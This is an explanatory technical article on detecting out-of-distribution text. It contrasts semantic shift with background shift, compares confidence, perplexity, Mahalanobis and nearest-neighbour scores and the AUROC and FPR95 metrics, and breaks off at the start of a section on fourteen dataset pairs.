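# Semantic shift versus background and style shift in detecting unfamiliar text

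## What a detector of unfamiliar text does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection recognises inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can abstain instead of answering. It is needed because a text classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical model that keeps making confident diagnoses on cases it should have passed to a doctor.

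A news classifier trained only on stories about politics, business, sport, health and travel will assign a story about an archaeological dig to one of those five topics, all of which are wrong. It may well label a tweet about an election correctly as politics, but the tweet is still unfamiliar because it is short, informal and full of abbreviations, unlike the training stories. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) built a test much like the first case from HuffPost stories. They trained on the five most frequent news categories and held out the other 36 as unfamiliar material.

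Both texts are unfamiliar, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training stories. The text about the dig belongs to a new class (a semantic shift), while the tweet belongs to an old class but is written in a new style (a background shift). A detector that catches one kind of shift can easily miss the other.

### From text to abstention

Most detectors begin with an encoder, a language model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a vector of several hundred numbers. A scoring rule then reduces the embedding, or in some methods the classifier's output or the text itself, to a single number $S(x)$. The detector compares that number with a threshold $\lambda$:

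$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{in-distribution} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{unfamiliar} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

On an unfamiliar text the system abstains, which in practice may mean asking a person or gathering more information.

By convention, the engineer sets $\lambda$ so that 95% of in-distribution texts pass. This requires only familiar texts, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) lists among the advantages of its method. It matters because nobody can collect in advance a fair sample of everything that might turn up. (An oracle classifier does learn from labelled examples of both groups, but researchers use it to measure how separable the groups are, not as a detector.) At this threshold, the detector abstains on about one familiar text in twenty, however good the score is. With a better score, it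 catches more unfamiliar texts at the same false-alarm rate.

### Pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders

The usual encoder in studies of text is RoBERTa, whose smaller version has 110 million parameters. It goes through two rounds of training. In pre-training it learns from a large and varied body of general text, without labels, by predicting words that the training procedure has hidden. In fine-tuning, an engineer puts a classification layer on top and continues the training on the labelled texts of one task. The standard objective is the cross-entropy loss,

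$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct label $y_i$ of each training text $x_i$.

Fine-tuning greatly improves classification. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested a model on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 discussion groups. The pre-trained model got 5.3% right, about chance for 20 classes, and a single pass of fine-tuning over the training data raised this to 79.1%. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights of the whole encoder, which changes the embedding of each text. Every detector that works on embeddings therefore has two versions, one using the embeddings from before fine-tuning and one using those from after. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic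 Features*.

A detector measures whether a text resembles the dataset the engineer chose for the task, not whether the text is new to the language model. RoBERTa's pre-training data very probably contained stories about archaeology, perhaps many, but the story about the dig is still unfamiliar to the news classifier because it is compared with the task's own data. Uppaal and colleagues state in a footnote that "in-distribution" refers to the task's dataset, not the pre-training data.

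### Four scores

**Confidence.** A classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns the raw output $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ into a probability. The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities:

$$\text{Conf}(x) = \max_{k} \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The confidence score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any topic, and a low score counts as unfamiliar. With five topics, the score can never fall below 0.2, because five probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be smaller than that. The method needs labels to train the classifier, but nothing extra after that.

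The confidence score can be misleadingly high. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who introduced it as a baseline, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The noise was still fairly easy to detect because real digits tended to score even higher, and a detector only needs familiar inputs to score above unfamiliar ones. In a text experiment close to the archaeology case, they trained a simple classifier on 15 of the 20 newsgroups and tested it on messages from the other five. Average confidence on those messages was 65%, but the score was much worse at separating them from familiar messages than it had been at separating noise from digits, though still better than chance.

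**Perplexity.** This score comes from a generative language model such as GPT-2, which predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right\}.$$

If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means the model predicted the tokens as well, on average, as if it had given four options equal probability each time. A text with high perplexity counts as unfamiliar. Arora and colleagues first fine-tune GPT-2 on the in-distribution texts, without labels, so that it predicts that kind of text well.

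Without averaging over tokens, the score can fail badly, because every further token lowers a text's total probability and so makes long texts look improbable. Arora and colleagues tried the unaveraged log-probability with IMDB, a set of paragraph-length film reviews, as the familiar data and SST-2, a set of film-review snippets of a sentence or two, as the unfamiliar data. In nearly every pairing of a review with a snippet, the unfamiliar snippet got the higher log-probability.

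**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, developed this score for image classifiers, and researchers on text took it over. Write $z$ for the embedding of the input. From the labelled training data one computes the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and a single covariance matrix for all classes together, which records how far embeddings scatter around their own class mean in each direction:

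$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is the distance to the closest class:

$$\text{MD}(x) = \min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

(Strictly, this is a squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.) A text with a large value counts as unfamiliar. Unlike Euclidean distance, this score uses the inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ to account for how much familiar texts vary in each direction. An embedding 2 units from the class mean contributes $2^2/4 = 1$ if it lies along a direction in which familiar texts have a variance of 4, but $2^2/0.25 = 16$ if the variance is 0.25. The score is therefore most sensitive to departures along the directions in which familiar texts vary least. On one pair of image datasets, Lee and colleagues found that it beat Euclidean distance and confidence.

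The formula assumes that the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Computing the class means requires labels, but an engineer without labels can treat the whole collection as one class.

**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Sun and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption on their own image embeddings with a statistical test, and the embeddings failed it. Their alternative assumes no shape at all. It scales every embedding to length 1, so that only direction counts, and then measures the distance from the input's embedding $z$ to its $k$-th closest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ among the in-distribution embeddings:

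$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

A text with a large distance counts as unfamiliar. The rule needs in-distribution texts but no labels, unless the encoder is fine-tuned. The value of $k$ is not fixed. Sun and colleagues used 50 or 200 depending on the dataset, while Chen and colleagues averaged the distances to the 10 closest neighbours.

| Score | Sign of an unfamiliar text | In-distribution data it needs |
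|---|---|---|
| Confidence | low value | texts with labels |
| Perplexity | high value | texts only |
| Mahalanobis distance | high value | texts with labels (or one class for all) |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | high value | texts only, plus labels if the encoder is fine-tuned |

The threshold rule accepts high values of $S(x)$, so three of the four scores must be negated or inverted before they are used in it. Chen and colleagues do this explicitly, with $S = 1/\text{PPL}$ and $S = -\text{MD}$. Arora and colleagues print a "perplexity" without the minus sign in the exponent, which makes it the inverse of perplexity, and Uppaal and colleagues print the Mahalanobis score without the minus sign that their own rule requires. The direction of each score therefore needs checking before the methods are reimplemented from the formulas.

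### AUROC and FPR95

To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar texts and look at how well the scores separate them. Suppose a detector gives these distances:

- familiar texts: 1, 2, 3, 4, 7
- unfamiliar texts: 5, 6, 8, 9, 10

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text ranks as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. The detector ranks 23 of the 25 possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. The two errors occur because the familiar text scored 7 ranks above the unfamiliar texts scored 5 and 6. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the detector separates the groups well but in the wrong direction, as the unaveraged log-probability did above.

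AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but that is also a weakness, since a working detector must have one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar texts, then measures the share of unfamiliar texts it also accepts. A lower FPR95 is better. With five familiar texts, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be just above 7. The detector then also accepts the unfamiliar texts at 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. The AUROC for the same ten scores is 0.92, which makes the detector look much better.

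Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar texts are in practice. If 10 of 1,000 incoming texts are unfamiliar, a detector that catches all 10 and flags 5% of the rest raises about 60 alarms, of which about 50 are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, so they also report precision-based measures.

### Two opposite measures at 95%

Papers also define the 95% figure in opposite ways. Uppaal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use the definition just given, in which the detector accepts 95% of familiar texts and they count the unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Arora and colleagues require the detector to flag 95% of the *unfamiliar* texts and count the *familiar* ones it flags by mistake. Chen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both call their measure FAR95 despite this difference.

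In the example, Arora's version requires flagging all five unfamiliar texts, so the threshold drops to just below 5. This also flags one familiar text, the one at 7, giving 20% compared with 40% under the first measure. If that familiar text moved from 7 to 11, AUROC would fall to 0.80. The first measure would jump to 100%, because any threshold that accepts that text accepts every other text too, while Arora's would stay at 20%. With thousands of test texts, a single outlier would not matter, but the first measure would still depend heavily on the oddest familiar texts and Arora's on the most ordinary-looking unfamiliar ones. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same if one swaps the two groups and reverses the scores.

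One cannot compare 95% figures from different papers without checking how each paper defines them. Chen and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both tested a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size, with SST-2 as familiar text and IMDB as unfamiliar text. Arora and colleagues report a FAR95 of 8.6%, and Chen and colleagues report 64.65%. The two percentages measure different errors, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because the AUROCs also differ (0.979 for Arora and colleagues, 0.797 for Chen and colleagues). Lee and colleagues instead report the share of unfamiliar inputs *detected* when 95% of familiar ones pass, so higher is better. Their headline improvement from 45.6% to 90.9% corresponds to a fall in FPR95 from 54.4% to 9.1%.

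The two kinds of measure can rank detectors differently, even within one paper. When Arora and colleagues split DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia texts in 14 classes, into familiar and unfamiliar classes, confidence had a higher AUROC than perplexity (0.888 against 0.754), but perplexity had the better FAR95. They suggest this is because AUROC accumulates over all thresholds while FAR95 uses a single point.

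## Background shift and semantic shift defined

Whether a change in the input is a change of meaning depends on what the classifier predicts. A sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, whether they are about films or books. But for a classifier that sorts reviews by subject, book reviews may be a new class. Arora and colleagues base their definition on this dependence on the label.

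### Features that depend on the label

They start from a representation $\phi(x)$ of the text, such as its embedding. They assume that it splits into semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)]$$

$$p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$$

$$p(\phi_b(x)\mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x)\mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

The top line makes the two parts disjoint, so every feature belongs to one or the other. The middle line makes them independent, so knowing a text's background features doesn't help predict its semantic ones. The bottom line distinguishes them, because it says that background features are equally common in every class $y$ and semantic features are not. In film reviews, "beautifully" is semantic because it probably occurs more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, while "movie" is background because it occurs about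 equally often in both.

The $p$ in these equations is the true distribution of the texts, not a model's estimate of it. Whether a feature is semantic or background therefore does not depend on the classifier, which may ignore a semantic feature or wrongly rely on a background one.

A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_s$ between training and use, and a background shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_b$. Arora and colleagues illustrate background shift with a move from IMDB's film reviews to GoodReads' book reviews. Words of praise such as "best" stay roughly the same, while "book" replaces "movie". Their example of semantic shift is a flight-booking dialogue system that receives a request for meal vouchers. If none of the system's classes covers vouchers, any class it picks will be wrong.

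Real texts fit these assumptions only loosely. A single word can belong to both parts. For example, "terrifying" marks a review as about a horror film and is also praise in such a review. Independence is even harder to defend, because a new topic usually brings its own vocabulary and style. Compared with a story about an election, a story about an archaeological dig has a new subject, names of ancient periods and perhaps longer explanations. Arora and colleagues accept that the two shifts often happen together and classify each case by the more prominent one, but they give no way of measuring prominence.

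The equations also allow background features to change what semantic features indicate about the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of film and car reviews, and half of each are positive. "Unpredictable" is praise for a plot and a complaint about steering, and "predictable" is the reverse. If both words are equally common in both genres, and all other words work the same way in both, then genre alone does not help predict the label and every equation above holds. But a reader still has to know the genre to tell whether "unpredictable" is praise. Ruling this out requires the further assumption that semantic and background features are independent *within each class*, which the equations do not imply. Arora and colleagues use this assumption to derive how confidence responds to the two shifts.

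### Where the distinction came from

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the split into background and semantic parts while working on bacterial genomes. They found that the probability a generative model gave to a DNA sequence depended heavily on the share of its letters that were G or C, an overall statistic that ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. They therefore treated each position in an input as either background or semantic, and used a ratio of two likelihoods to cancel the background. In text, they count frequent function words such as "the" and "of" as background and the remaining words as semantic.

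Arora and colleagues adopted Ren and colleagues' split between semantic and background features but changed the meaning of "semantic". Ren and colleagues count any pattern specific to the in-distribution data as semantic, whether or not it relates to the labels. In a collection of film reviews, the word "movie" would therefore be semantic. Under Arora and colleagues' equations it is background, because it is equally common in positive and negative reviews.

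Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that what counts as semantic depends on the task. A picture of a kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but not for one that recognises objects, which should identify the bed despite its odd surroundings. They conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs is too broad a problem to be meaningful without a specified context.

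Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, put the distinction in terms of classes instead of features. If the training labels are $\{y\}$ and the labels of the new data are $\{\bar{y}\}$, a semantic shift requires

$$\{\bar{y}\} \cap \{y\} = \emptyset,$$

so every new input comes from a class absent in training. In a non-semantic shift the classes stay the same but take a different form, such as sketches of objects that the classifier knows from photographs. Their image collection, DomainNet, shows the same kinds of object in several visual styles, which makes it possible to vary class and style separately. Only photographs of one group of classes are familiar. Photographs of the other classes are then a semantic shift, sketches of the familiar classes a non-semantic one, and sketches of the other classes both at once.

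Definitions by class and by feature usually agree, because a new class tends to change the features that separate the old ones. Several of the hard cases below arise when the two definitions disagree.

### Related terms

Machine learning has older terms for changes in data that partly overlap with background shift and semantic shift. The table applies each term to a classifier trained on film reviews labelled positive or negative.

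| Term | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background shift | features unrelated to the label | book reviews arrive |
| Semantic shift | features related to the label, typically through a new class | neutral reviews arrive |
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same | book reviews arrive, or reviews become more strongly worded |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$, while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same | the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 80% |
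| Concept drift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | "sick" turns from a complaint into praise |
| Task shift | the question the system has to answer | pairs of sentences arrive, to be checked for whether one implies the other |

**Covariate shift** is the term most often used as a synonym for background shift. For example, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, contrast "label-altering" semantic shift with "label-preserving" covariate shift. The formal definition of covariate shift is broader, however. If reviewers start to write more extreme praise and criticism, this is covariate shift because each review still has the label it would have had before, but it is not background shift because semantic features change.

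Arora's definition of semantic shift is loose enough to include label shift, a change in the proportions of the classes. Suppose "beautifully" occurs in 10% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. If the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 80%, the share of all reviews containing the word rises from 6% to 8.4%. This counts as a semantic shift under the definition because the distribution of a semantic feature has changed, even though every review belongs to a familiar class and looks like the training reviews of that class. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, avoids the problem by counting a change in the class distribution $P(Y)$ as semantic shift only to the extent that new classes appear.

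**Concept drift** causes the most serious confusion. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey, treat "concept shift" and "semantic shift" as one thing and define it as

$$P^{\text{train}}(Y\mid X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(Y\mid X),$$

whether or not $P(X)$ changes. Yet they illustrate it with a new class, a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. The formula fits that case poorly, because the training distribution contains no foxes and so has no $P(Y\mid X)$ for them to compare with. It fits the change in the meaning of "sick" much better, but there the text itself may be identical to one in the training data. A detector that only compares texts with training texts cannot notice such a change. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift just as the survey does but reserves semantic shift for new classes, so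 the two works agree on one term and not on the other.

Arora et al. exclude **task shift** from their scheme because users normally know what a system is for, so a sentiment classifier will rarely receive text meant for a different task.

Researchers also describe test sets as **near** or **far** from the training data, a distinction that also differs from the one between semantic and background shift. In *COOkeD*, near sets differ from the familiar data only by semantic shift, and far sets also have covariate shift. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) judged nearness by human intuition. Their familiar data were HuffPost headlines in seven categories. They counted both headlines from ten other categories and tweets on similar topics as near, although the tweets averaged about 30 words and the headlines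 about 10. They counted film, hotel and restaurant reviews as far. A near set in their benchmark can therefore contain a large background shift, which the definition in *COOkeD* excludes.

Some papers define the terms without reference to labels. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) separates an image into coarse structure and fine detail. A change in the coarse structure is semantic shift, and a change in the detail that goes with a given structure is covariate shift. This separation can be computed for any image, but the coarse structure may not be what a classifier is supposed to recognise.

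### Hard cases

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The datasets SNLI and MNLI use three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. RTE has only entailment and non-entailment. If a classifier trained on RTE receives a contradiction from SNLI, the label's name is new, but the pair belongs under non-entailment. Arora and colleagues count these dataset pairings as background shift because the change of source outweighs the change of labels. That is reasonable, but it means that finding new classes requires knowing what each label covers as well as its name.

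Arora and colleagues use a set of IMDB reviews that crowdworkers edited as little as possible to flip the sentiment. They class this as semantic shift because the edits change the words that determine the label. Under Hsu and colleagues' definition, the shift must be non-semantic because both classes are known. Under Tamang and colleagues' definition, it is a covariate shift because any reader would have given the edited review the same label before the shift.

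Even Arora's classification is open to doubt. If the editors turn as many positive reviews negative as negative reviews positive, the overall frequency of words like "best" and "worst" may hardly change. The reviews may instead combine familiar features in new ways, such as a positive verdict next to details that usually accompany a negative one. That would be a change in how semantic and background features occur together, which the independence assumption rules out. Confidence and perplexity both detect these reviews poorly.

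Suppose a passage describes the founding of a university but never names its first chancellor, and a user asks who that was. The topic and vocabulary are familiar, but Arora and colleagues list unanswerable questions as semantic shift. This makes sense if the system must always return an answer from the passage, because no such answer is right. Detecting the shift requires checking whether the passage contains the answer, because the question alone doesn't show this. If the training data include unanswerable questions labeled "no answer", the same question becomes in-distribution.

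A class can be only partly new. Ahmed and Courville mention the liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger. They think a classifier that knows only lions and tigers should give each a probability of one half. The liger has a new label, but its features lie between those of known classes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Long, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a sorites paradox (the puzzle of how many grains make a heap), because some inputs with new labels are so close in meaning to familiar ones that unfamiliarity has no obvious starting point. Their benchmark therefore grades test images by the degree of each shift instead of dividing them into familiar and unfamiliar.

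### New classes that a classifier cannot detect

*Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot detect some new ones. In the paper's main example, a classifier trained to tell collies, huskies and chihuahuas apart has learned features of breeds, so it has some chance of noticing that a beagle is new. If the training data instead put all breeds into one class, "dog", alongside classes for other objects, the classifier has no reason to learn about breeds.

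1. A post-hoc detector, meaning one that an engineer adds to a finished classifier without retraining it, relies on that classifier's outputs or internal features.
2. Training on the known classes leaves the classifier sensitive only to features that differ between those classes.
3. A new class can match a known class in all of these features and differ only in others.
4. The classifier's outputs then have the same distribution for both classes, and no scoring rule based on them can separate the two.
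5. If every new class counts as a semantic shift, some tests of semantic shift are therefore unsolvable for such detectors.

To prove the middle steps, they model each class as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_i$ and the same unit variance in every direction. The semantic space contains all directions in which the class means differ:

$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \ldots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

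The remaining directions form the covariate space, in which all known classes have the same mean. A linear classifier trained on these classes has zero weight on the covariate space. So if two groups of inputs have means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ with the same projection onto $\mathcal{S}$, the classifier's outputs for the two groups are identically distributed.

A small simulation by Long and colleagues is consistent with this. It placed four known classes in four dimensions, with means that differed only in the first two. The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.514 when a new class differed from a known one only in the other two dimensions, and 0.793 when it differed in one of the first two instead.

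They then tested the dog example on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes 126 dog breeds. One network learned 100 breeds as separate classes. Another learned the same 100 breeds as a single class, plus 99 classes of other objects. Both had to distinguish the known breeds from the 26 others.

| Detector | 100 breeds as separate classes | 100 breeds as one class |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.732 | 0.508 |
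| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.741 | 0.500 |

All ten detectors tested fell to between 0.484 and 0.523 once the breeds were merged. With the same network, confidence still reached 0.824 when the new classes were other kinds of object, so the low scores were not simply due to a bad network. The result for nearest-neighbour distance is especially informative because that score uses the network's internal features, while the proof covers only detectors that use its outputs.

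The claim that training removes every other feature is the weakest part of the argument. The proof assumes a linear classifier, balanced predictions throughout training and a condition on the signs of the classifier's weights, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for more general training. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of unit variance in every direction. For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$. If the means differ only in the first of two dimensions, but the dimensions have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, those weights are proportional to $(1, -0.5)$, so the classifier responds to the second dimension even though the class means are equal there. Unit variance in every direction rules this out by making features independent within each class,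 the same assumption that Arora's equations leave out.

With text, there is another reason to doubt that the impossibility proof covers every detector. Pre-training uses no class labels, so an encoder's embeddings can contain distinctions that the task's labels never required. Fine-tuning may weaken these distinctions, but the proof doesn't imply that it removes them. Perplexity doesn't use a classifier at all. The proof therefore applies only to detectors whose information comes solely from the known labels.

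The problem can be worse than the dog example suggests. If the classes are "dog" and various other objects, "dog" is the correct answer for a beagle, so failing to flag it does no harm. *ImageNet-OOD* gives a more troubling case, in which a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles is given an image of a cat. The classifier might equally well have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case it would wrongly label the cat "dog".

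The same thing can happen with text. An assistant might have two classes, booking a flight and cancelling a flight. Every training request mentions a flight, so the word "flight" does not help separate the classes, and the classifier may rely only on the verb. It would then treat a request to book a hotel as a request to book a flight. Hsu's definition makes this a semantic shift because the request belongs to a new class, but Arora's equations make it a background shift because the change from "flight" to "hotel" affects a feature that was unrelated to the label. The assistant should abstain in either case.

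Long and colleagues respond by restricting the test to what they call the tractable setting, where an unfamiliar class must lie at least some minimum distance from every known class *within the semantic space*. This stops researchers from blaming a detector for missing what its classifier could not represent. It also excludes the hotel request from the test, although users still send such requests. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) start from a similar observation in *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, but they fault the detectors. They argue that a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes "cannot be expected to identify OOD points" and that there is no simple fix. This conclusion is more useful for a system that has to abstain on hotel requests, because it suggests that the system needs information from outside the classifier.

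### What depends on a stated task

One can check whether a feature is background by comparing how common it is in each class, but this requires labelled texts. With only a set of unlabelled film reviews and a set of unlabelled book reviews, one can measure how much the two sets differ, but not how much of the difference is semantic.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) proposes a way around this. It describes "semantics" as hard to define rigorously and suggests choosing a proxy, a distribution that stands in for everything unfamiliar. The semantic features of the familiar data are then those that the proxy lacks. This definition needs no labels, but which features count as semantic depends on the choice of proxy instead. For example, "movie" is semantic if the proxy is book reviews, but probably not if it is reviews of television films.

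Sometimes one has to state what each label covers as well as list the labels. The hotel request belongs to the class "booking" but not to the class "booking a flight". The training texts are the same under both descriptions, so the choice between them cannot be settled by the feature equations or by more data of the same kind, and someone has to specify which is meant. Even then, naming the shift does not settle whether the system should abstain, since a classifier may handle book reviews well or fail on them badly.

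## Why confidence and likelihood react to different shifts

Confidence is an estimate of $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each class given the text, while perplexity is based on $p(x)$, the probability of the text itself. If a text splits into semantic and background features, as the previous section described, a change of background alters $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* derives this difference and tests it on simulated data and real text.

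### Why the background cancels

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class as

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

If semantic and background features are independent within each class, $p(x\mid y)$ is the product of $p(\phi_s\mid y)$ and $p(\phi_b\mid y)$. Background features are equally common in every class, so the second factor is simply $p(\phi_b)$. Then

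$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(\phi_s\mid y')\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y')} = \frac{p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(\phi_s\mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

The factor $p(\phi_b)$ cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. A sentiment classifier whose outputs matched these probabilities exactly would give a book review the same confidence as a film review with the same words of praise.

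Nothing cancels in the probability of the text:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(\phi_s) + \log p(\phi_b)$$

An unusual background and an unusual meaning both lower this sum. In the derivation, likelihood therefore still responds to semantic shift, but it combines the two shifts in one number, so ordinary variation in the background can hide a change of meaning.

The result for confidence describes the true probabilities, which a trained network only approximates. Training fits the network's predictions to the training texts but doesn't directly constrain its predictions for backgrounds absent from them. The cancellation also fails if genre changes what a word indicates. For example, "unpredictable" can be praise in a film review and criticism in a car review.

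### Two classes and two features

A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose each text has one semantic feature $s$ and one background feature $b$. Two equally common classes have their centres at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and each forms a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in both directions. The exact confidence and density are then

$$\text{Conf}(s,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|s|}}, \qquad p(s,b) \propto \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-b^2/2}\left(e^{-(s-1)^2/2}+e^{-(s+1)^2/2}\right).$$

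The background feature $b$ doesn't appear in the formula for confidence. The table omits a constant that is the same for every density.

| Point | Position | Confidence | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | centre of a class | 0.88 | 0.568 |
| $(1,5)$ | same meaning, very unusual background | 0.88 | 0.000002 |
| $(0,0)$ | between the classes | 0.50 | 0.607 |
| $(6,0)$ | far beyond one class | 0.99999 | 0.000002 |

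At $(1,5)$ the density falls sharply while confidence does not change, as in the background shift of the derivation. At $(0,0)$ confidence drops to its minimum of one half, but the density is slightly higher than at a class centre. The centres are so close together that the two clouds overlap heavily, making the midpoint the densest point. If the centres were at 3 and −3 instead, the density would be about 0.011 at the midpoint and 0.5 at a centre, so a likelihood score could detect the gap.

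The last row is a semantic shift that confidence does not detect at all. Confidence drops when new meaning falls between the known classes, but rises when it falls beyond one of them. For example, a classifier of politics and sport might receive a story about a court ruling, full of ministers, governments and legislation. If law is a separate topic, the story belongs to a new class, but the classifier may give politics a higher probability than it does for most political stories.

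Confidence has trouble detecting new texts even between the classes, because some familiar texts lie there too. In this example, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts is a confidence of about 0.55. A new class centred at $(0,0)$ with the same spread would have only about 8% of its texts below that threshold, and the AUROC would be 0.64. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of their position paper, describes this as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. A classifier can be unsure which known label fits even when the input is familiar. In their test, uncertainty scores separated familiar ImageNet photographs containing several labelled objects from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A likely equivalent in text is a review that praises the acting and complains about the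 plot.

### The simulation with 200 features

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes small changes of meaning harder to detect with a density score. Suppose there are 200 independent features, each with variance 1. The squared distance of a familiar text from its class centre then averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. Moving one semantic feature by 5 units adds 25 on average, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. With only two features, the average and standard deviation are both 2, so the same move is obvious. A background shift of half a unit in each of 160 of the 200 features adds 40 on average, because the small changes add up.

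Arora and colleagues simulated data of this size, with two classes centred at 1 and −1 on every semantic feature and both at 0 on every background feature. This let them calculate the exact class probabilities and densities, so training errors couldn't affect the comparison. The best classifier for these data gives background features a weight of zero.

For semantic shift they used 40 semantic and 160 background features, and varied how many semantic features the familiar and unfamiliar data shared:

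$$r = \frac{|\mu_s \cap \mu_s^{\text{Shift}}|}{|\mu_s|}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_s^{\text{Shift}}$ are the two sets of semantic features. An overlap rate $r$ of 1 means no semantic shift, and a rate of 0 means the largest shift. The paper's text mistakenly describes a larger $r$ as a stronger shift, but its results follow the correct reading. Confidence and likelihood both performed at chance with complete overlap and nearly perfectly with none. With partial overlap, confidence generally did better.

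In the background shift experiment, every background feature moved by the same amount, and the split between semantic and background features varied in steps of 20. Density detected the larger shifts. Detection by confidence did not improve as the shifts grew, because the background features have zero weight.

The simulation confirms the algebra, but its semantic shift is probably an easy one for confidence to detect. Replacing features that separated the old classes leaves less evidence for either class, so the new inputs tend to fall between them. A different kind of shift would be needed to produce the case at $(6,0)$, where the new inputs carry extra evidence for an old class.

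### Fourteen dataset pairs

For real text, Arora and colleagues compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2. They chose versions of nearly equal size (110 and 117 million parameters) and fine-tuned RoBERTa for three passes over the familiar data and GPT-2 for one. Their printed perplexity formula lacks the usual minus sign, so more surprising texts get lower values, and they flag texts with low values as unfamiliar.

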